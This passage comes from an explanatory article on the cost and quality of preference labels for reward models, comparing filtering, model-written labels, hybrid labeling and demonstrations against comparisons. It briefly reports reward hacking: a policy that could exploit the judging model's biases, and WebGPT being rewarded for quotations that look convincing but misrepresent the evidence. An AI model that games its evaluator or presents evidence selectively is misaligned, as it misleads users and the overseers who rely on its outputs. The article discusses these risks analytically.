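| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The random sample has the highest average, 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the high-agreement set and the set with a range of agreement levels. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random sample had a similar mix to the set with a range. Yet the two differ by 0.34 on factual consistency, so chance probably explains many of the smaller differences. The results are good evidence against training only on contested pairs, but they give little reason to prefer a carefully chosen mix to a random one.

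Lin and colleagues had more success with a filter based on score gaps. They trained a reward model on the HH-RLHF data, measured the gap it gave each pair, and trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4 then judged how often the resulting policies beat the dataset's preferred responses:

| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
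| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best filtered subsets contained 40% to 60% of the pairs. The last two columns both report the best of several subset sizes, so they look better than a typical run, but filtering still leads by 6 to 9 points.

However, on 1,000 held-out pairs, the filtered reward models chose the human-preferred response only about as often as the others did. Lin and colleagues report a gain in "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model gives to the preferred response, but this figure also rises when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Larger score gaps also have the same effect as a weaker penalty for drifting, which may explain part of the policies' improvement. It can't explain all of it, because filtering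 also raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6% with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The filter probably helped because many of the labels it removed were close to random. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest.

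Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and another on all those in Stiennon and colleagues' summary data. They then reversed the labels each model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary data. For HH-RLHF, which was labeled by lightly supervised crowdworkers, the correction raised a DPO-trained policy's win rate against the supervised model from 51.0% to 55.7%. For the summaries, whose labelers Stiennon and colleagues had trained, the rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 4,000 test prompts.

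### Checking labels again with better information

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered a much messier set of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Most of the pairs weren't labeled by people. In a test on an earlier version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on their initial reward model. When they checked the pairs first, scores kept rising as they added more.

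The researchers first had people verify labels under strict rules. Checkers had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Over eight rounds, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, they used only reward models and language models. In the end, they kept 26 million pairs.

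A smaller experiment shows which part of the human checking mattered:

| What the people checking labels could use | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No checked pairs added | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, other models and the full rules | 74.2 |

Each row used a different set of pairs, and scores from these sets differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The 0.4-point gain from plain rechecking could therefore be due to chance. A second label may likewise add little if it comes from someone with no better information, while one person with a search engine and clear rules can add a lot. In a related test, selection by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and selection by people raised it by 2.3.

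When Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on some of the pairs they had discarded and added them back, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The original labels on those pairs must have been wrong more often than right, at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

These results don't contradict those of Stiennon and colleagues. Stiennon's team had about 65,000 comparisons from people who followed the same instructions, so discarding a label usually lost useful information. Liu's team used sources that followed many different standards, and it could discard a third of its pairs and still have 26 million. It also replaced bad labels with better ones, whereas Stiennon's team only removed them. Stiennon's team measured accuracy on new labels from its own labelers, but many of the benchmarks Liu's team used have checkable answers, which favors labels from people who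 look up the facts.

### Buying more comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the dataset added 1.1 points of accuracy, but each doubling costs twice as much as the last. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons takes 8,000 new labels, while going from 64,000 to 128,000 takes 64,000 for about the same gain. At that rate, starting from 64,000 comparisons, five more points would take about 23 times the data, or 1.5 million comparisons. Doubling the size of the model added 1.8 points, so a model seven times as large would also gain about five points. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because human disagreement limits accuracy.

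The starting model still matters a great deal with modern data. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on the same 26 million pairs. Among those based on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the average benchmark score rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion, or about 2.2 points per doubling in size. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored 85.8, which is 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 model of the same size.

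*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers a wider range of dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human labelers. In some experiments, they added noise by drawing each label at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm fit the gains in reward well across model sizes and noise levels. These gains are in the large model's reward, not in accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with Stiennon and colleagues' points per doubling. The large model also has a single set of preferences, unlike a group of people. Each prompt had 300 pairs, so even the largest dataset covered only 1,000 prompts, far fewer than a team would normally use for that many comparisons.

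More data may also help with only some preferences. Liu and colleagues say other researchers found in 2025 that learning improves with scale for objective preferences but not for subjective ones. If that holds generally, more labels would help a team whose labelers disagree about style less than a team whose labelers miss factual errors.

### Using a language model as the labeler

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from OpenAI's models with labels from crowdworkers. The human labels cost $300 per 1,000 and the model labels $12. The models agreed with the majority label from three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with it 66% of the time. By this measure, the models were about as good as a single human labeler.

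Training results were less even. The researchers trained policies on comparisons for 10,000 instructions, and people compared the policies' responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time and the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, up from 44% for the supervised model that both started from. GPT-4's labels provided about half the improvement that human labels did. With 805 test instructions, the 5-point difference is about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. The experiment also used the same number of labels from each source, although the $3,000 spent on human labels would have bought 250,000 model labels at $12 per 1,000.

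So many cheap labels might not make up the difference, because a model tends to make the same mistake on every pair of a certain type, and more data doesn't remove shared errors. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people and 10% for GPT-4 with a single prompt. Although GPT-4 was much more consistent, it agreed with people no more often than they agreed with each other. Asking it again would mostly produce the same answer, even when that answer was wrong.

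The simulated labelers shared some errors that were easy to identify. They preferred whichever response came first in the prompt and responses from the model doing the labeling. Shuffling the order fixes the first problem. A model's preference for its own responses is harder to remove, and it matters most when a developer uses the same model to write and judge responses. People and models both preferred longer answers and lists, so neither kind of label can correct that bias in the other.

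A team can easily miss such errors if the model that labels the data also evaluates the policy. With human labels, policies improved and then got worse as training against the reward model continued. With GPT-4's labels, the researchers saw no such decline, but GPT-4 also judged the policies, so a policy that learned to exploit GPT-4's preferences would have kept winning. Partly for this reason, Xu and colleagues used Claude to evaluate policies trained on labels from GPT models.

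Newer models are much more capable, but they can still make the same mistake as each other. In 2026, several wrongly judged Baig and colleagues' research proposals by how well the proposals answered the original question.

### Dividing the work between people and models

People can label the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), a post from the research institute Ai2, describes a method for finding these pairs. The researchers started with the MultiPref dataset, which has both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs, and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two kinds of labels. They then fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's RewardBench score from the kinds of pairs that people labeled, such as those with long prompts or similar responses. With the formula, they could search for a good mixture without training a reward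 model on each one.

A mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human-labeled data on RewardBench. At the AlpacaFarm prices, it would cost about $119 per 1,000 labels instead of $300, not counting the labels needed to fit the formula. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models. Because the method was designed to predict RewardBench scores, a high score on that benchmark doesn't show that the mixture captures people's preferences better. The benchmark may also favor GPT-4's labels because many of its pairs are checkable.

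Xu and colleagues needed far fewer human labels. In their method, GPT-4o labels every pair and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice. Strongly supported labels are usually right and strongly contradicted ones are usually wrong, so the method reverses the contradicted labels without human review. People label the pairs ranked just above these, where the answer is less clear. A new reward model then trains on the labels that are probably right and on the human labels, which are each repeated several times to give them more weight. The process then starts again.

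With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the summary data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. The table shows how often policies trained on each set of labels beat the supervised model:

| Labels used | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
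| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues looked up the "human" labels for this experiment in the existing datasets, after reversing the 20% to 25% that their first reward model disagreed with. That reward model had learned from all the original human labels, so the 6% drew indirectly on the other 94%. The corrected labels are also easier to predict than real ones, because they agree with a reward model by design. The accuracies of 88% and 90% therefore don't show how well the method would predict people's choices. The most useful result is that targeting clearly beat random selection under the same conditions. The saving would probably be smaller in a real project, because people would make mistakes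 on the difficult pairs that the method sends them.

### A procedure for spending the budget

1. Have three people label about 300 randomly chosen pairs. This gives the agreement rate to within about 4 points and a small test set with more reliable labels.
2. Have one or two language models label the same pairs, with the order of the responses shuffled. Compare each model with the majority, and a person with the majority of the others. Then read the model's mistakes. If most involve one type of prompt, send that type to people. If a model does badly overall, don't use its labels.
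3. Spend most of the remaining human budget on single labels for new pairs. Buy repeat labels for training only if a new pair costs more than about two thirds as much as a label.
4. Keep low-confidence labels from a trained team unless tests show that they hurt. With public or lightly supervised data, try removing, reversing or rechecking the labels that a reward model contradicts, and give the people who recheck them better tools than the original labelers had.
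5. Train one reward model on half the data and another on all of it. If the second half adds only about a point of accuracy, try a larger or different starting model before buying more labels.
6. Judge every change on human-labeled pairs that played no part in filtering or routing, and have people compare the final policies.

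## Comparisons against written demonstrations: time, money and what each teaches

A developer can also pay labelers to write answers instead of comparing them. A fair test of the two methods would use equally skilled people for both and count their hours. Stiennon and colleagues didn't run such a test. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which was trained on comparisons, to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. But the supervised model had learned from the posters' summaries, which cost nothing and were often poor. A fair test would have required the trained labelers to spend as long writing summaries as they had spent comparing them, which was thousands of hours, and the researchers called that prohibitively expensive.

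Several of the same researchers ran the test a year later on a different task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels and recorded how long labelers took to produce each kind of label.

### The book-summary experiment

Labelers can't read a novel for every label, so the method cuts each book into passages. The model summarizes the passages, then summarizes groups of those summaries, repeating this until it has one summary of the book. The test of demonstrations against comparisons covered only the first step, in which the model summarizes passages from the start of a book in at most 128 tokens. The same trained labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons.

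The team trained 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 models on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For the models trained on 5,000 and 10,000, labelers then compared pairs of each model's own summaries, making about as many comparisons as there had been demonstrations for that model. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

| Training data | Labeler time | Quality of the summaries |
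|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About the same as with 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Clearly better than with 20,000 demonstrations |

The hours are the number of labels multiplied by the time each one took. A labeler spent about 2.5 minutes reading a passage, then either 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes comparing two, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4. To save reading time, labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, which gave three comparisons per reading. Each comparison should then take 2.3 minutes. The measured time was 1.8 minutes, perhaps because labelers had only three summaries to read, instead of the six in three separate pairs.

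The table uses the measured time of 1.8 minutes. At 2.3 minutes, the smaller mixed dataset would take 730 hours. Without any shared reading, it would take 875 hours, still less than the 1,080 hours for demonstrations alone.

The saving looks larger if we count only the labels the team added. Starting from 5,000 demonstrations, they could get about the same improvement by adding 5,000 more demonstrations, which took 540 hours, or 5,000 comparisons, which took 150. Comparisons were about 3.6 times as efficient per hour at that stage. Beyond 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons were also more efficient per label, because additional demonstrations helped less and less. Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons become the better choice once the policy reaches a certain quality.

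### How reading time changes the price

Shared reading accounts for much of the difference in price. If reading takes $R$ minutes, writing takes $w$, judging a pair takes $c$, and a labeler judges $n$ pairs per reading, then

$$\text{demonstration} = R + w \qquad\qquad \text{comparison} = \frac{R}{n} + c$$

Wu and colleagues found that reading a whole book took over 12 hours and writing the summary took over an hour more. The table's figure of ten minutes for judging two summaries of a book is an assumption.

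| Material | One demonstration | One comparison per reading | Three per reading | Ten per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Whole book | 13 hours | 12.2 hours | 4.2 hours | 1.4 hours |

A single comparison of book summaries takes only about 6% less time than writing a summary, since nearly all the work is reading. When a labeler makes ten comparisons per reading, each takes about a ninth as long as a demonstration. Demonstrations benefit less from shared reading. When labelers wrote several summaries of one passage, they were much alike, and the team soon stopped asking for them. Labelers also found it hard to write several distinct summaries of one book.

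A model learns less from ten comparisons about one book than from ten comparisons about different books. The 5,000 comparisons in the experiment probably covered only about 1,700 passages, while the 5,000 demonstrations they replaced could cover up to 5,000. The comparisons still did as well as the demonstrations.

### Cheap per improvement, expensive per bit

Wu and colleagues point out that comparisons did this well although each one yields less than one bit of information, while a demonstration can yield thousands. How many depends on how much of the text the model could already predict. GPT-3 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so 128 completely unpredictable tokens would carry about 2,000 bits. Real sentences are far more predictable. If the model typically gives the actual next token a one-in-eight chance, each token carries 3 bits and a 100-token summary carries 300.

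Three comparisons among three summaries amount to a ranking, which carries at most 2.6 bits, or 0.86 per comparison. With these figures, the two kinds of label compare as follows:

| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler time | 6.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Information | About 300 bits | At most 0.86 bits |
| Time per bit | 1.3 seconds | At least 2.1 minutes |
| Time to raise quality from the level of 5,000 demonstrations to that of 10,000 | 540 hours | 150 hours |

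In this experiment, comparisons cost about 100 times as much as demonstrations per bit of information, but less than a third as much for the same improvement in the policy. The common claim that preference labels are cheap per unit of signal therefore holds here only if "signal" means improvement rather than information. The figure of 300 bits is a rough guess, but the conclusion would be the same with 30 or 3,000.

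### Why comparisons improve a model so much

Most of the information in a demonstration concerns wording that hardly matters. In an invented example, a labeler's answer about the moon landing begins "Astronauts flew to the moon." Partway through training, the model gives "Astronauts" a 25% chance as the first word, with "People" and "Explorers" about as likely. It gives "moon" a 90% chance at the end, with most of the rest going to "Mars." The loss is 1.39 for "Astronauts" and 0.11 for "moon," so training pushes much harder on the choice between near-synonyms than on the choice between the moon and Mars. When a labeler compares an answer about the moon with one about Mars, the label depends mainly on the destination.

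Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons partly because imitating written demonstrations does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym. Imitation also trains the model to reproduce weak demonstrations along with good ones.

InstructGPT's first training step shows the same difference between predicting words and writing well. After one pass through the demonstrations, the supervised models got worse at predicting demonstrations they hadn't seen. Ouyang and colleagues still trained them for 16 passes, because more training kept improving both their reward model scores and labelers' preference ratings.

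Comparisons also let labelers judge the policy's own mistakes, whereas a person who writes a summary never sees what the policy would have written. If the policy tends to invent motives for characters, it will do so in some samples and not in others, and labelers can penalize this directly by ranking those samples lower. Demonstrations without invented motives discourage the habit only indirectly. In the book experiment, labelers compared samples from the model that the team was about to improve.

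Judging can also be easier than writing, for models as well as for people. A model can recognize a good route through a maze if it has learned that such a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one, it must have learned which way to turn at every junction. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why a reward model might need less data than a policy.

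One study tested two ways of using the Reddit summary comparisons. The first trained the policy directly on the human comparisons with DPO. The second trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 of the policy's summaries for each post, and ran DPO on the best and worst of the 25. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had less data.

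This seems odd, because the reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward model learns a fairly simple rule for judging summaries, which narrows the search for a good policy. If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. They tested this on two such tasks. With summaries of only two words, the reward model added about one point at most. It added nothing when the score was word overlap with a particular reference summary. To predict that score well, a reward model would practically have to know the reference summary, and a policy that knew it could copy it.

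Both results fit the explanation, although the two-word task also differed in that GPT-4o had written the summaries in its training pairs. The experiments test two ways of using the same comparisons, neither of which involves written demonstrations. They make it plausible that judgments are easier to learn from than examples, but only the book experiment measured the difference in labeler time.

### Whether comparisons can replace demonstrations

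Wu and colleagues always added comparisons to at least 5,000 demonstrations, so their results can't show whether a developer could skip demonstrations entirely. A policy that hasn't been trained on the task may produce outputs too poor to be worth comparing.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested mixtures of training data ranging from only demonstrations to only comparisons. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school math problems. Total budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples, and they used DPO to train on the comparisons. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixture usually contained more comparisons than demonstrations.

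On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. The larger dataset's extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 comparisons brought no visible gain. For summaries, this result probably understates the value of demonstrations, because the demonstrations were again the Reddit posters' own summaries, while the comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues' trained labelers.

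Comparisons alone did badly, especially in math. The untrained model often replied to a math problem with a bare answer, even when told to use numbered steps. DPO discourages large departures from the starting model, so it was slow to teach a new format. In a check of 50 responses, a model trained on 10,000 comparisons showed somewhat more step-by-step reasoning but still didn't follow the required format. Spending a tenth or less of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and raised math scores by 15% to 20%. Adding demonstrations improved instruction following more gradually, as that task required a smaller change in style.

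Together with the book experiment, this suggests buying between several hundred and several thousand demonstrations before moving to comparisons. The right number will depend on how far the starting model's answers are from the desired kind. Raghavendra and colleagues may also have underestimated the value of comparisons, since they trained policies on them directly, and Swamy and colleagues got better results from the same comparisons by using a reward model. In math, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

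The book experiment also compared the two kinds of data on only one task and at one model size. Its margins of error account for variation between labels but not between training runs. Comparisons may also have had a built-in advantage, because the experiment used labelers' judgments both to train the policy and to evaluate it.

A poorly tuned baseline can have a similar effect. In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues at first saw a much larger gap between reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations alone. They closed much of it by adjusting how long the model trained on the demonstrations and how randomly it picked its words. A fair comparison of the two kinds of data requires tuning the demonstration-trained model as carefully as the other model.

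### What InstructGPT's dataset sizes mean

InstructGPT's widely quoted figures of 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 ranked prompts are a poor guide to the cost of either. The demonstration set had 12,725 training prompts, of which labelers wrote 11,295 and customers 1,430. Many of the labelers' prompts consisted of an instruction and several worked examples. A labeler might write "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and supply five tweets with the right answers. Ouyang and colleagues turned that into five training examples, each with one tweet to classify and the other four as examples in the prompt. Labelers therefore thought up well under 12,725 tasks.

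The answers were also short. Demonstrations averaged 38 tokens (median 18) on prompts from labelers and 88 tokens (median 39) on prompts from customers. All the demonstrations, including those for validation, total about 620,000 tokens, or the length of a few novels.

Labelers had to read and rank at least 133,000 responses, four or more per prompt, which probably took more work in total than writing the demonstrations. A demonstration can be as short as the word "Positive" after a tweet, which takes a few seconds to write, and ranking several answers to the same prompt could easily take longer.

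After the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was trained on the rankings, its answers beat those of the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. This shows that the rankings helped a great deal, but not that they were a better use of money than more demonstrations, because OpenAI didn't train a model on the demonstrations it could have bought instead.

### Long answers and answers that are hard to check

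Comparisons are slower when answers are long, because the labeler has to read two of them. Each comparison took about ten minutes for WebGPT, but 1.8 minutes for passage summaries. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people searching the web and writing an answer, and 21,500 comparisons, of which they used 16,000 for training.

A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the comparisons were still worth buying. Labelers preferred the policy trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.32 in reward score. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, so closing that gap with demonstrations would have taken about two and a half doublings, or 27,500 more demonstrations. The 16,000 comparisons took about 2,700 hours. The extra demonstrations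 would have taken less time only if each took less than about six minutes, and finding sources and writing a paragraph with references almost certainly takes longer.

The estimate extends the trend far beyond the team's 6,000 demonstrations, and it is sensitive to the preference rate. If the rate had been 54% instead of 58%, demonstrations would have been cheaper whenever each took less than 20 minutes, which makes the comparison much less clear-cut. However, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning and won 68% of the time. This takes no further labels, but the model has to write 64 answers to every question.

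WebGPT's best answers also beat those of its own demonstrators 56% of the time. One wouldn't normally expect imitation alone to achieve this, although Nakano and colleagues note that it could if the model were more consistent than the people it copied. When labelers can recognize a better answer than they can write, more of their demonstrations may never make the policy as good as training on their comparisons could.

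All this depends on labelers seeing the errors. Nakano and colleagues found that labelers had trouble spotting subtle made-up claims, so they had the model quote its sources. A labeler can check a claim against a quotation much faster than they can research it from scratch. But this method also rewards the model for quoting whatever labelers find convincing, even if the quotations don't represent the evidence fairly.

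The book project ran into the same problem when it made judging cheaper. Its labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, not against the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler who saw only the passage could easily have approved. Labelers also agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were confusing.

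Lower agreement between labelers can erase most of the price advantage of comparisons. By the rough formula for randomly reversed labels, if agreement falls from 73% to 60%, a developer needs about 2.3 times as many comparisons. An advantage of 3.6 to 1 in labeler time would shrink to about 1.6 to 1. Demonstrations also get worse on hard tasks, because people who can't spot an error in an answer will sometimes make it themselves. Agreement rates don't measure how often this happens.

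For expert work, whether comparisons cost less than written demonstrations depends on who has to judge the answers. If both tasks require a doctor, the hourly rate is the same, so the faster task costs less. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to be most useful where good demonstrations take a great deal of skill or time. That is true if less skilled people can judge the answers or experts can judge them quickly, but neither is guaranteed. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which would cost about $180 at $100 an hour.

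### Prices and a worked budget

Companies usually don't disclose what they pay people to label data for leading models. For their cost estimates, Raghavendra and colleagues used figures from older papers: $0.67 for a human comparison and $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example. They put the ratio of the example price to the comparison price between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, but these figures give between 1.5 to 1 and 0.75 to 1. At the low end, writing is cheaper than comparing. However, the price for written examples comes from a 2021 paper on building benchmarks and probably covers writing shorter than a full answer.

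The timings from the book experiment make a more consistent basis. If $0.67 pays for 1.8 minutes of comparing, labeling costs about $22 an hour, and a 6.5-minute demonstration costs $2.42. (The hourly rate is only what these two numbers imply, and current rates may be quite different.)

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | $15,450 |
| 10,000 demonstrations | $24,200 |
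| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | $30,900 |
| 20,000 demonstrations | $48,400 |

A developer with $31,000 could buy about 12,800 demonstrations, or 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons. In the book experiment, the mixed dataset beat even 20,000 demonstrations, which would cost $17,500 more, so it is clearly the better purchase on labeling costs alone.

The computing cost of reinforcement learning can use up part of the saving. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $15,400, or most of the $17,500. Wu and colleagues used at most a fifth as many training episodes, so they probably spent less, although their texts were longer. DPO avoids most of this cost. Picking the best of several answers does too, at least until the model has many users.

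In the book experiment, a comparison was worth about as much as a demonstration once the model had learned from 5,000 demonstrations, so a developer at that stage should buy whichever costs less. If demonstrations cost $0.50 and comparisons $0.67, the developer should buy demonstrations. If writing demonstrations required an expert at $100 an hour but ordinary labelers could still make the comparisons, a demonstration would cost about $10.80, or 16 times as much as a comparison, and the developer should buy comparisons instead.

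Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated other prices for the math and instruction tasks, with a demonstration costing between a fifth of and ten times as much as a comparison. At most of these prices, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations first and then mainly comparisons. Spending more on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison.

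### When a model writes the demonstrations

Demonstrations are much cheaper when a language model writes them. In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each math solution that GPT-4o wrote and $0.0011 for each preference it gave. Ten thousand of these solutions would cost $23, about the same as one hour of human labeling at the rate above. One human comparison, at $0.67, costs as much as about 290 solutions.

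When an existing model already does a task well, a developer can get the initial demonstrations from it for almost nothing and doesn't have to choose between paying people to write and paying them to judge. The saving in labeler time from the book experiment therefore no longer matters much for such tasks.

Copying another model has the same weakness as copying people, since it gives the policy little reason to become better than whoever wrote the examples. A company training the strongest model in its field also has no better model to copy. It still has to decide whether its experts should write answers or judge them, and the main thing to measure is how long they take to judge a pair reliably. Timing the same experts on both tasks with a few dozen prompts would cost little compared with a full dataset.
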